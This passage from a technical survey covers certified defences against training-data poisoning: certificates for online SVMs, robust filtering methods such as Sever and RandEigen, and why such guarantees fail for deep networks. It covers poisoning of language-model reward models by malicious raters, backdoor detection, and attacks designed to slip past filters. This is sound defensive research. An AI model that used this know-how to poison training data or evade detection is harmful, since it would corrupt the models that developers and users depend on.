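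The first step bounds the parameters. If θ starts with length at most 1/σ, it stays within that length, because each training update multiplies θ by 1 − ση and then adds at most η to its length. This step alone loses nothing, but the later steps depend on the size of the region it allows, which is large when regularisation is weak. At σ = 0.01 the limit is 100, far longer than θ is likely to become in training.

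The second step splits the problem according to whether the poisoned point has a margin of at most 1, and so moves the model, or a larger margin, and so does not affect it. The certificate is the larger of the two resulting bounds. It holds even if the attacker alternates between the cases, although the proof chooses λ separately for each, because a poisoned point at z = 0 has the same effect as a point with a large margin. The first case therefore covers everything the attacker can do, and the split does not loosen the bound.

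The third step gives each clean point a flag qᵢ, which is 1 if the point's margin is at most 1 and 0 otherwise, and then lets the flag take any value from 0 to 1. The constraints that tie the flag to the margin use a constant of 1 + 1/σ, much like those in the big-M integer program for the 0–1 loss, and they are weak for the same reason. At σ = 0.01, a clean point with margin 0 should have a flag of 1 but may have one as low as 1/101. The relaxed problem can therefore remove most of the clean data's influence on the model, but lowering a point's flag also reduces that point's contribution to the harm, which is multiplied by the same flag.

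The earlier example with clean points at 1 and −1 shows how much relaxing the flags can weaken the bound. All the clean points have z = 1. With ε = 5%, σ = 0.01 and a very small learning rate, the real model settles near θ = 1 with almost no loss, whatever the attacker does. With exact flags, a quadratic λ proves a bound of about 0.01. Relaxed flags also allow a state the real model can't reach, in which the model stays at θ = −1, the attacker sends z = −1 and every clean flag equals 0.042, so the weakened clean data exactly balance the poison. The harm in this state is 0.084, so no choice of λ can bring the relaxed bound below that.

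The fourth step uses McCormick bounds to replace each product of a flag and the parameters, qᵢθ, with a new variable and four linear inequalities per coordinate. For a coordinate t of θ, the new variable p must satisfy |p| ≤ q/σ and |p − t| ≤ (1 − q)/σ. These inequalities force p = qt when q is 0 or 1, but allow a wide range of values when q is between them. With q = 1/2, t = 0 and σ = 0.01, the true product is 0, but p can be anything from −50 to 50.

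The remaining problem is quadratic, and its dual is a convex program with a matrix inequality, as in the mean-estimation case. Taking the dual can add a further gap because there are now several quadratic constraints instead of one. At this step, the paper's appendix assumes that the products qᵢθ are never negative, which is wrong whenever a parameter is negative and could make the certificate too low. The theorem in the main text doesn't need this assumption. Bose and colleagues say the same analysis extends to linear classifiers with more than two classes.

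### Choosing the learning rate and regularisation

The certificate requires the clean distribution, which an online learner seldom knows in advance. Bose and colleagues therefore use related tasks to choose the learning rate and regularisation. They minimise the average, over those tasks, of the clean loss plus κ times the certificate, and set κ using held-out validation data. For example, they used the handwritten-digit pairs 4 and 9, 5 and 8, 3 and 8, and 0 and 6 to choose settings for telling 1 from 7. They searched five learning rates from 0.00005 to 0.005 and five values of σ from 0.003 to 0.06.

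They tested this on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with 1% to 5% poison. A ResNet18 network, already trained on other images, turned each image into a feature vector. They reduced these vectors to the 30 directions with the most variation and used the result as the SVM's input. They then ran three attacks with access to the parameters at every step: one large gradient step on the poisoned point, several small gradient steps, and flipping the label of an existing point.

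The loss under the strongest of these attacks was always below the certificate, as a valid certificate requires, but this is weak evidence that the certificate is close to the real worst case. The two gradient attacks choose points for their immediate harm, without the planning used in the control methods of Zhang and colleagues. The certificate also bounds the hinge loss, so it limits the error rate only indirectly. At θ = 0 the hinge loss is 1, so a certificate above 1 does not rule out a classifier that has learned nothing.

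Settings chosen with the certificate had lower certificates and lower losses under attack than the "No Defense" settings, which Bose and colleagues describe as arbitrarily chosen. Settings tuned for accuracy on clean data would be a fairer comparison, since ordinary tuning might bring some of the same benefit.

### Learning a reward model from ratings

One test concerns reward models, which predict how people would rate a language model's answers. Developers use these predictions to fine-tune the language model, so malicious raters could influence its behaviour. Bose and colleagues used HelpSteer, an open dataset of prompts and responses with scores from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They used BERT, an older pretrained language model, to convert each prompt and response into features, which they again reduced to 30 directions. They then trained the reward model,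 a linear function of these features, online with the hinge loss.

Poorly chosen settings left the reward model more vulnerable on both helpfulness and correctness, according to both the certificates and the attacks, as in the image results. The setup is quite far from practice, though. BERT stays fixed, so the certificate covers only the final linear layer and assumes that nobody has poisoned BERT's own training data. It also doesn't bound the effect of poisoning on a language model fine-tuned using the reward.

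The hinge loss is also an odd choice for graded scores. When the scores are rescaled to between −1 and 1, a middling score of 2 becomes 0, so that example has a loss of 1 under every model and has no effect on training. A score of 3 becomes 0.5, and its loss reaches zero only if the predicted reward is at least 2, while a top score of 4 needs a predicted reward of only 1.

### Limits and later work

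Bose and colleagues say that each new type of learner needs extra work to make the bound computable. For the SVM, a quadratic λ was manageable because the update is linear in θ once the flags are fixed. They leave deep learning, particularly from human feedback, to future research. They also suggest that AI could help find better choices of λ, since other researchers have trained transformers to discover Lyapunov functions, which play a similar role in proving that physical systems are stable.

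No later work seems to have extended this certificate to neural networks. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds a network's parameters through every training step, but for a known dataset. An attacker who knows the data and all the training settings can work out the whole run in advance, so reacting to the model during training gives no advantage.

The closest successor is about continual learning, in which a model trains on a sequence of tasks. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) also assume an attacker who knows the current model, and they study learners that limit how far each task can move the parameters. They prove that no such learner can guarantee that its error shrinks to zero as tasks accumulate if the attacker can poison a constant share of the tasks and shift their data in a consistent direction,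 even when each shift is small. Their proof uses nearly the same one-dimensional averaging as the example above, where lowering the learning rate never brought the harm below 0.04.

If the number of poisoned tasks stays fixed, a defence is possible even against very large changes. Hu and Duan's method compares each pair of consecutive updates in a way that cancels the influence of earlier tasks, and discards both tasks if the result is unusually large. For linear regression with poisoned labels, the remaining error falls in proportion to K²/T when K of T tasks are poisoned. In tests with 10 of 100 tasks poisoned, the method detected every attack, both on a linear layer over a pretrained network and on a small network trained from scratch. The proof covers only the linear case, and Hu and Duan leave large networks to future work.

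*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) gives a guarantee for language models, but of a different type. It covers a method that adjusts a model using many users' preferences, and it bounds the probability that poisoned preferences change the final model at all. To have a significant effect, an attacker would need to control a number of preferences per round that grows with the square root of the number of users, even with full knowledge of the system and unlimited computing power.

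## Guarantees that rest on assumptions about the clean data

The certificates so far require the defender to know either the clean data or the distribution behind them. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that a minority of bad data can't ruin, assumes only that the clean data are well behaved, for example that their variance is limited in every direction. Its guarantees cover any attack of a given size, even if the defender never sees the clean data on their own. However, the assumption is hard to check once the data contain poison.

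### The trace that poison leaves

Suppose 90% of a dataset is clean, and the clean points have 100 features and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. A typical clean point is then about 10 away from the mean. The attacker puts the other 10% of the data at the point (1, 1, …, 1), which is also 10 away from the mean, so a sphere filter would probably keep these points. A filter that checks one feature at a time would probably keep them too, because each feature is only one standard deviation from its average.

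The poison moves the average by 1 in the direction of (1, 1, …, 1). The variance in that direction becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 9.9, while in every perpendicular direction it is 0.9. The top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is the direction of greatest variance, therefore points at the poison. The squared distance from the overall average along this direction is 81 for the poisoned points and averages 2 for the clean points. Removing the points with the largest squared distances removes the poison and almost no clean data.

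The median of each feature, a classical robust estimate, does worse here than the plain average. It moves by 0.14 per feature, for a total error of 1.4, which grows with the square root of the number of features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that estimators that work one coordinate at a time miss oblique directions.

If a share ε of the data moves the average by δ, it contributes at least δ²(1 − ε)/ε to the variance in that direction. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship, simplified to δ²/ε, to explain why spectral filtering works. The relationship also limits how far an attacker can move the average while staying hidden. In the example, poison that adds at most 1 to the variance can move the average by at most 1/3. No method can remove this error entirely. If the defender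 knows only that the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction, the best possible error is σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)) up to a constant factor, according to *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (2020). This limit does not depend on the number of features.

### A semidefinite program for untrusted data

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, apply the idea to any model with a convex loss. Let fᵢ(w) be the loss of point i under parameters w, and let α be the share of points that are clean. Ordinary training looks for one w that suits all the points, so a single extreme loss can drag it a long way. Charikar and colleagues instead give every point its own parameters wᵢ and solve

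minimise over all wᵢ and Y: Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ(wᵢ) + λ · trace(Y), subject to Y ⪰ wᵢwᵢᵀ for every i.

The weights cᵢ start at 1. By the Schur complement, each constraint is equivalent to requiring a matrix built from Y and wᵢ to be positive semidefinite, so a semidefinite programming solver can handle it. The constraints put every wᵢ inside one ellipse, and the penalty on the trace of Y keeps that ellipse small. Poison can affect the clean points' parameters only by changing the ellipse.

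For example, if nine clean numbers equal 1 and one poisoned number equals 100, their plain average is 10.9. With squared loss and λ = 1, the semidefinite program keeps the clean points' parameters at exactly 1, while the poisoned point's parameter moves to 50 and stretches the ellipse.

A second step finds the points responsible for the stretching. For each point, the algorithm computes how much the loss would rise if the point used an average of at least αn/2 points' parameters instead of its own. Points with a large rise lose weight. In the example, the poisoned point's loss rises from 2,500 to about 7,760 and the clean points' losses don't rise, so the poisoned point's weight falls to zero. The published algorithm takes this step only if the trace of Y exceeds 6r²/α, where r is the greatest length allowed for w. That can't happen with a single parameter, but the calculation is the same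 in higher dimensions. Charikar and colleagues prove that the clean points keep at least half their total weight throughout.

The final ellipse contains parameters whose expected loss on clean data is within 18Sr/√α of the best possible, where S is the largest standard deviation of the clean points' gradients, in any direction and at any allowed w. These parameters are a weighted average over the clean points. The defender can't compute that average without knowing which points are clean, so at this stage the defender has an ellipse rather than a model.

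This holds even when most of the data are corrupt. If α is one half or less, an attacker can imitate a complete clean dataset that has a different answer, and no algorithm can tell which is real. Charikar and colleagues offer two ways around this:

- In list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns several candidates and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. If 20% of the data are clean, five candidates are enough. This requires strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at no less than a fixed rate in every direction.
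- In semi-verified learning, the defender also has a few trusted examples and uses them to choose within the ellipse. For losses that depend on w only through its inner product with the features, one trusted example can be enough.

The candidates can still be rather inaccurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, so semi-verified learners built on them were inaccurate too.

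The bound guarantees almost nothing for classifiers. Charikar and colleagues work through logistic regression on bell-shaped data, where S and r are both roughly constant, so the allowed excess loss is a multiple of 1/√α. But w = 0, which makes no prediction, already has a loss of only log 2, or about 0.69, so they call the bound essentially vacuous in this case. The hinge loss has the same problem, since its value at w = 0 is 1. The program would also have about 34 million unknowns for the Enron spam data, which has 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features.

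### Sever

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, replace the semidefinite program with ordinary training and repeated filtering:

1. Train the model as usual on the points that remain.
2. Compute the gradient of each point's loss at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Score each point by its squared component in that direction.
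5. If the average score is too high, draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove every point at or above it, and start again. Otherwise stop.

The reasoning is the same as for the shifted average. To hold the parameters in the wrong place, a few poisoned points need gradients that are large and point in a consistent direction, which inflates the variance in that direction. (The printed algorithm compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of σ, but the proof needs their average and σ².)

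In the earlier example with ten clean points at 1 and −1 and a bad point at x = 12, training the SVM gives w = −1/12. Each clean point has a gradient of −1. The bad point's margin is exactly 1, so Sever uses 0 as its gradient. The bad point scores 0.83 and each clean point 0.008, and removing the bad point brings w back to 1.

Sever's main theorem assumes that, at every allowed w, the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and their average is within σ√ε of the average gradient on new data. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns an approximate critical point of the expected loss on clean data, where the slope is at most a constant times σ√ε plus the error of the training algorithm. The theorem doesn't require a convex loss, but if the loss is convex, it is also within about rσ√ε of its minimum at that point. Strong convexity improves this bound to a multiple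 of σ²ε.

For SVMs, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the expected hinge loss is within a constant times ε^(1/4) of the best possible, provided that few clean points lie near any one flat boundary. This bound is weak because ε^(1/4) is 0.32 with 1% poison, before multiplying by the constant. The proof also requires a number of examples on the order of the number of features divided by ε. For Enron with 1% poison, that is about 500,000 examples, more than a hundred times as many as the dataset has.

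### Results on spam

Sever did much better on Enron than the theorem guarantees. Diakonikolas and colleagues generated 96 attacks with the method of Koh and colleagues, and compared Sever with filters based on distance, loss or gradient length. With 1% poison, Sever's worst test error was 7.34%, while the worst errors of the other defences ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. The error without poison was 3%.

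With 3% poison, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. Some poisoned emails were correctly classified after the first round of training, so their gradients were zero and they blended in with the clean emails. Sever could detect them only after it had removed other poison. Six of 48 attacks exploited this, and a third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% under all six.

These results somewhat favour the defender. The researchers added the third round after seeing the attacks succeed, used the true share of poison to decide how many points to remove, and tuned regularisation on clean data. They selected the attacks that hurt Sever most, but the method that generated those attacks was designed to evade other filters.

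Later work has improved the theory for linear classifiers. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) reduces the weight of suspicious points and then minimises a weighted hinge loss. It tolerates a constant share of malicious examples, whereas an earlier analysis allowed only a share proportional to the margin between the classes. This stronger guarantee assumes that clean points have many other clean points near them. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) adapts the method to problems in which only a few features matter.

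### Gradients in a deep network

For a linear SVM, the gradient of the hinge loss is either −yx or 0, so bounding the features bounds the gradients at every w. In a network, the gradients also depend on the weights. Suppose a network multiplies one feature by ten weights in turn, and yx is always positive with variance 1. If nine of the weights are 2 and the tenth is −2, the network misclassifies every point, and each of the gradient's ten entries is 512 times yx in magnitude. The gradient's variance in the worst direction is then 10 × 512², or about 2.6 million. Sever's σ has to cover every allowed setting of the weights, so it can be very large even if the data are harmless.

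Gradients in real networks also vary much more in some directions than in others. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) recounts earlier measurements of gradient covariance in deep classifiers, which found many small eigenvalues and a few very large ones. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that this pattern is common in practice and that Sever doesn't take advantage of it. Large clean variance makes poison harder to detect. In the first example, suppose the clean variance along (1, 1, …, 1) were 100 instead of 1. The same poison would move the average by 1, but the variance in that direction would go from 100 to 99, which would not look suspicious.

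The theorem's second condition is even harder to meet. The proof that it holds requires on the order of p/ε examples, where p is the number of parameters. BERT, a fairly small language model by current standards, has about 134 million parameters, so with 1% poison p/ε is more than 13 billion.

With far fewer examples than parameters, a network can fit all its training data, including the poisoned examples. Every gradient of the hinge loss is then zero, so Sever removes nothing and returns the poisoned model. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the clean training gradients no longer resemble the gradients on new data.

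Even when the theorem applies, an approximate critical point may be a bad model. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) proves that, for any finite dataset that a flat boundary can separate, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) has a local minimum with an average loss above 1/2. On at least half of the points, every unit outputs zero, and the network fits the rest with more margin than the loss requires. The slope of the loss at this minimum is exactly zero, so the network would satisfy Sever's guarantee.

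### Recent attempts with networks

One alternative is to filter gradients at every training step, before the network fits the poison. Diakonikolas and colleagues described a version of this but found it slower than Sever. Finding the top eigenvector takes a lot of computation, so later implementations split the gradient into chunks and filtered each separately. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) showed that an attacker can then bias every chunk slightly, so that the total error again grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

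Lee and colleagues avoid chunks by randomly projecting the gradients to a much lower dimension. They tested their method, RandEigen, mainly in federated learning, where many participants compute gradients on their own data and a server averages them. Under the chunk attack, with 20% of participants malicious, a BERT sentiment classifier was 45% accurate without a defence, 44% with an older filter and 93% with RandEigen. In ordinary centralised training on MNIST, RandEigen reduced the success rate of two targeted poisoning attacks from over 85% to below 5%.

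RandEigen's proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. It limits the error in the average gradient to √20 × (2/ε + 2) standard deviations of the clean gradients, which is about 116 when ε is 1/12 and about 900 when ε is 1%. The bound gets worse as the amount of poison falls, whereas the σ√ε bound in Sever's analysis improves. Lee and colleagues also warn that an attack might bias each step only slightly and still reach its goal over the course of training.

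Other defences look for traces of poisoning in what a network has learned. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) found that backdoored images stand out in a network's internal representations because the trigger is a strong clue to the label, and used spectral methods to remove them. *GradSentry* (2026) filters fine-tuning data for language models by examining the spectrum of each example's gradient. It caught all the poisoned examples at every poison share tested, from 1% to 90%, but this is a test result, not a certificate. With 5% poison or less, its average F-measure was 82%, so roughly three in ten of the examples it flagged were clean.

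*Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) changes the loss function and proves that, in the limit of extreme outliers, the estimates don't diverge with up to 50% contamination. This is robustness only in the weak sense used for the breakdown point of robust SVMs.

Attackers can also exploit the error that robust methods have to allow. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed attacks that trade some damage for a lower risk of detection, and tested them on linear regression and deep networks. Existing defences failed to stop them, and in some cases left the model worse than no defence would have. The researchers argue that the assumptions behind Sever and similar methods usually fail against such attackers. That isn't quite right for Sever, because its variance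 condition concerns only the clean data. Its guarantee can hold while a stealthy attack does damage within the permitted error, which grows with the share of poison. In the first example, poison that adds no more than 1 to the variance can move the average by 0.33 if it makes up 10% of the data, and by 0.65 if it makes up 30%.

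## Which steps fail for a deep network

The certificate that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang derived for SVMs does not extend to neural networks. Some steps of the argument become false, and others remain true but become uninformative or require too much computation.

### Training can miss the minimum

For any loss function, letting the attacker see the weights before choosing the poison still gives an upper bound, U, on the minimax loss M, because extra information can't hurt the attacker.

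U is harder to compute, though. For a network of ReLU units, finding the allowed point with the highest loss is much the same task as finding the worst change to a test input. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) notes that certifying a network against such changes is NP-complete. The proof that the computed attack comes close to the limit also needs a convex loss.

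The more serious problem is the link between M and the trained model. M uses the lowest training loss that any weights can achieve, and SVM training reaches it. Steinhardt and colleagues warn that with a non-convex loss, the attacker could steer training to a worse solution.

A network with one hidden unit is enough to show this. Its output is f(x) = v·max(0, wx) − 1, and the training data are the usual ten clean points, five at x = 1 labelled +1 and five at x = −1 labelled −1. Any positive w and v with vw ≥ 2 give zero hinge loss on all ten. The defender rejects points with |x| > 2, starts from w = v = 1 and trains on one example at a time with a learning rate of 0.6. The attacker adds one point at x = 2 with label −1.

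The best weights for this dataset have vw = 2. They classify every clean point correctly, and the total loss of 4 comes entirely from the poison. No other allowed point gives a higher minimum, so M = 4/10 = 0.4. But training never finds these weights. The first time it uses the poisoned point, the update multiplies both weights by −0.2. The hidden unit now outputs zero for every positive x, so the network misclassifies the five points at x = 1, and their gradients are zero. Every other point has zero loss, so the weights never change again. On the clean data, the error rate is 50% and the average loss is 1, although M would limit both to 0.4.

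The order of the examples makes no difference here. An SVM trained with the same steps would recover, because each misclassified clean point would keep changing its weights. A learning rate of 0.1 would also prevent this failure, and a larger network has spare units, so the example doesn't show how often such attacks would work in practice.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions have a related problem. For an SVM, any weights that satisfy them are optimal, so an attacker or a certifier can replace training with a set of equations. For a network, the equations only require the gradient to be zero, which is also true of many bad solutions. In the example, w = v = 0 satisfies them for every dataset and misclassifies half the clean points. A certifier who allowed every solution could therefore never prove an error rate below 50%, even with no poison. The resulting bound is valid if training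 ends where the gradient is zero, but it may not be if the defender stops earlier, as is common with networks.

### A network can fit the poison as well

If training always found the minimum, M would be a valid limit on the clean training loss, but it would be almost useless for predicting how a large network performs on new data.

A network with enough hidden units can produce any outputs at any finite set of distinct inputs. The only training points it can't fit are those that share an input but have opposite labels, and each such pair has a total hinge loss of at least 2. If the clean data contain no such pairs, εn poisoned points can create at most εn of them, so M is at most 2ε. With 3% poison, this limit is 0.06 for every such dataset and every filter. With no poison, M is zero, but real networks still make mistakes on new data, so a limit on training loss can't be a limit on test error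 here.

A small example shows how large the difference can be. The clean points labelled +1 are at 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and those labelled −1 are at the negatives of these values. The attacker adds four points labelled −1 at 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. A network with nine ReLU units and an output offset can connect the training points with straight lines, so that its output equals the label at all 14 points and its training loss is exactly zero. But its output swings between +1 and −1 from 0.6 to 1.4, and it misclassifies half of the new positive examples in that range.

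The step that fails is replacing test loss with training loss, which worked for the SVM because the size of its weights was limited. A similar limit would help here. If the network's slope could not exceed 10, each neighbouring pair of points with opposite labels would have a total loss of at least 1, and the conflict would show up in the training loss.

A network large enough for training to reach the minimum reliably will often have a minimum close to zero, which certifies nothing. M is more informative for a smaller or more restricted network, but training may not reach it.

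### Two training steps written out

One way to avoid both problems is to describe each step of training instead of the minimum of the training loss. The online certificate in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* does this for a linear SVM, but the algebra makes it difficult for a network.

Take one hidden unit again, now without the offset, so f(x) = v·max(0, wx). The attacker can shift the features x₁ and x₂ of the first two training examples but not their labels y₁ and y₂. The starting weights w₀ and v₀ are known numbers. Two flags describe what happens at step t: aₜ is 1 if the hidden unit is active, and hₜ is 1 if the example's margin is below 1. With learning rate η and the hinge loss, the first step is

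w₁ = w₀ + ηy₁v₀·h₁a₁x₁ and v₁ = v₀ + ηy₁w₀·h₁a₁x₁,

and the second is

w₂ = w₁ + ηy₂·v₁·h₂a₂x₂ and v₂ = v₁ + ηy₂·w₁·h₂a₂x₂.

In the first step, only the flags and the feature are unknown. In the second, the weights are unknown too, because they depend on the first poisoned example. A lifting that handles one multiplication at a time has to represent nine products:

- In the first step, a₁ times x₁, and h₁ times the result.
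- In the second step's forward pass, w₁ times x₂ (which determines a₂), a₂ times x₂, w₁ times a₂x₂, and v₁ times the result (which determines h₂).
- In the second step's update, h₂ times a₂x₂, and then that product times v₁ and times w₁.

Predicting the label of a fixed test input adds two more. A linear SVM trained for the same two steps needs only three products: h₁x₁, w₁x₂ and h₂x₂.

Substituting the first step into the second shows what is different about the network:

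w₂ = w₀ + ηy₁v₀·h₁a₁x₁ + ηy₂v₀·h₂a₂x₂ + η²y₁y₂w₀·h₁a₁x₁·h₂a₂x₂.

The last term multiplies the two poisoned examples together. The network's output on a test input contains v₂w₂, which includes the product of the two features' squares. For fixed flags, v₂w₂ is a polynomial of degree four in the poisoned features.

In a neural network, the degree of the weights as polynomials in the poisoned features keeps growing during training. An SVM's weights are still linear in those features after ten steps, because each update adds a multiple of one example. With one hidden layer, the weights can have degree ten by then. With two hidden layers, each weight's gradient contains the product of two other unknown weights, so the degree roughly doubles at every step and can reach 1,023 after ten.

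Plain lifting handles only products of two variables. One solution is to give every intermediate result its own variable, so that each constraint contains at most one multiplication. Sosnin and colleagues write out the training of a general ReLU network this way for their integer program, with separate variables for the weights at every training step. A semidefinite relaxation of the same equations would be possible, but it would introduce slack at each product, and later steps would multiply quantities whose bounds are already too loose.

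The other solution is a higher-order lifting, in which the matrix has a row for every product of variables up to half the required degree. This usually gives tighter bounds, but the matrix grows very fast. Even with two poisoned images of 784 pixels each, two training steps and a single hidden unit, it would have about 1.2 million rows.

### How large the lifted matrix gets

A realistic network has many more weights. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, which is tiny by current standards, has 78,400 weights in its first layer, 100 in its second and 101 offsets, or 78,601 parameters. Lifting just these parameters gives a symmetric matrix with about 3.1 billion distinct entries, which take up about 25 GB at eight bytes each. The matrix that Steinhardt and colleagues used for the SVM filter is 7×7 and has 28 distinct entries.

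Computing time is a bigger obstacle than storage. One iteration on the larger matrix would take about 6 × 10²⁸ operations, by the earlier estimate for general-purpose interior-point methods. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need nearly 1,900 years. This calculation covers the weights at only one moment in training, and each further training step adds another set of weights.

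A cleverer formulation could shrink the matrix. The SVM problem reduced to seven vectors because the data appeared only in inner products. The data also enters a network's first layer only through inner products, since each hidden unit receives the inner product of its weights with the input, and training only adds multiples of training examples to those weights. A certifier could therefore work with the inner products between 100 initial weight vectors and the training points, and the matrix's size would no longer depend on the number of pixels. However, the multiples depend on the unknown flags and second-layer weights, so the products would still have a high degree. Limits on individual pixels would also be hard to express.

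### Certificates for networks with fixed weights

Semidefinite programming works for networks when the weights are known numbers. Researchers have used it since 2018 to certify that small changes to a test input can't alter a trained network's prediction.

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) bounded how steeply the output of a network with one hidden layer can change anywhere near the input. Computing the bound requires maximising over products of two sets of bounded variables, which they relaxed to a semidefinite program in the same way as Goemans and Williamson's network-splitting problem. The program depends only on the weights, so one solution for each pair of classes covers every input. They also used the bound as a penalty during training. The trained network had a 4.2% error on clean MNIST digits, and no attack that changes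 each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could raise its error above 35%.

A second method by the same researchers handles any number of layers. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, replace each unit's equation z = max(0, s) with three conditions:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0.

The last condition makes z equal to 0 or s, and the others make it the larger of the two. Because the weights are fixed, s is a linear function of the previous layer, so the only products are between pairs of inputs and activations. Lifting replaces these products with entries of a matrix that should have rank one, and the relaxation drops the rank requirement. For the network with 78,601 parameters, this matrix has 885 rows and about 390,000 distinct entries. A matrix for the weights would have almost 8,000 times as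 many.

In an example from the paper, the semidefinite relaxation gives a tighter upper bound than linear programming. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1, and two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂). The largest possible sum of their outputs is 2. A linear relaxation treats the units separately and gives an upper bound of 3. The semidefinite relaxation gives about 2.41 because it accounts for both units' dependence on the same inputs.

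The table shows results for three MNIST networks, again with pixel changes of up to 0.1. The first row gives the error under a standard gradient attack, and the others give the share of 1,000 test images that each method failed to certify. Two of the networks have one hidden layer of 500 units. The third has three hidden layers and was trained on adversarial examples, without any certificate in mind.

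| | Trained with the earlier SDP bound | Trained with a linear bound | Trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error under attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| New semidefinite relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear relaxation | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Earlier SDP bound | 35% | 93% | – |

The new relaxation was the only one that worked on all three networks. It relied on constraints that tie each squared activation to known limits on that activation. Without these constraints in the intermediate layers, it left more than 90% of the images uncertified, much as the 2006 SVM program fails without its diagonal constraint. A poisoning certificate would need similar limits on every weight after every training step.

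The semidefinite relaxation took about 25 minutes per image, compared with five for the linear relaxation. Later methods are faster or handle larger networks, but depth is still a problem. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studied the closely related problem of finding the smallest change to the input that brings the network's output within ρ of a target. Zhang proves that the relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under fairly mild conditions. With several layers, it is usually loose.

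The relaxation can be loose even for a single ReLU unit. Suppose the input is −1 and we want the smallest change to it that brings the output within ρ of a target of 1. The relaxation is exact if ρ is below 0.5 and loose if ρ is between 0.5 and 1. At ρ = 0.8, the smallest change is 1.2, but the relaxation gives a lower bound of only 1.04. The relaxation replaces each number with a vector, and it is exact only if all these vectors lie along the same line in every optimal solution.

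Boyer and colleagues also report that the relaxation gets looser as networks get deeper. This is a bad sign for using it against poisoning, because training is in effect a very deep computation in which each step adds at least one layer.

In their own tests on a nine-layer MNIST network with 200 units per layer, the basic relaxation took an average of 48,817 seconds per image, or more than 13 hours. A version that splits the matrix into smaller blocks took 906 seconds and certified 56 of 100 images. Their new method took an average of 5,054 seconds and certified 71. It checks all the wrong classes in one program, so its advantage is larger when there are many classes. On a network for 100 classes, it took 2,091 seconds per image, while the block method took 72,136 seconds for the single image they tried.

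Other researchers keep only part of the semidefinite constraint:

- Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, describe full semidefinite methods as impractical above about 10,000 neurons. They use semidefinite duality to derive a linear bound with one extra parameter per layer, for changes limited by their total (Euclidean) length. On a network with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, it certified 63.5% of images in 73 seconds each, while three standard methods based on linear bounds certified 2.5% to 6%.
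- Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, choose the products that seem to matter most and require only the corresponding 2×2 blocks to be positive semidefinite. They then save the more expensive relaxations for the classes that cheaper ones fail to rule out. On a fully connected MNIST network, this matched the semidefinite method's certified accuracy and cut the average time by up to 86%.

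None of these certificates protects against poisoning, because they treat the trained weights as fixed. A network that has learned a poisoned label can pass with a large safety margin, and the certificate then guarantees that small changes to the input won't correct the mistake. But the methods could be part of a poisoning bound, since computing U requires finding the worst input for fixed weights. Choosing a few important products, as Maleki and colleagues do, might also make lifted training steps more manageable, though they did not study training.

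### What theory rules out

Finding the best weights for a network is intractable in general. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that this is NP-hard even for a single ReLU unit. The proof encodes the set cover problem (deciding whether a given number of sets can cover every element of a collection) as training data, with one weight per set. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) shows that training networks with one hidden layer is NP-hard even when the data have only two features.

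With real-valued weights, the general problem is probably harder still. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) shows that training is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Part of the difficulty comes from allowing infinitely precise weights. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) limit the number of digits, as real computers do, and prove that training deep ReLU networks is then NP-complete. For deep networks whose units compute a polynomial of degree two or more, such as a square, the problem stays harder than NP under standard assumptions, because repeated multiplication can produce numbers whose individual digits are hard to compute, which doesn't happen with ReLU units.

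There are exceptions. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for training ReLU networks of fixed size in which each hidden unit feeds into at most one other unit. It is still not known whether every ReLU network of fixed size can be trained optimally in polynomial time.

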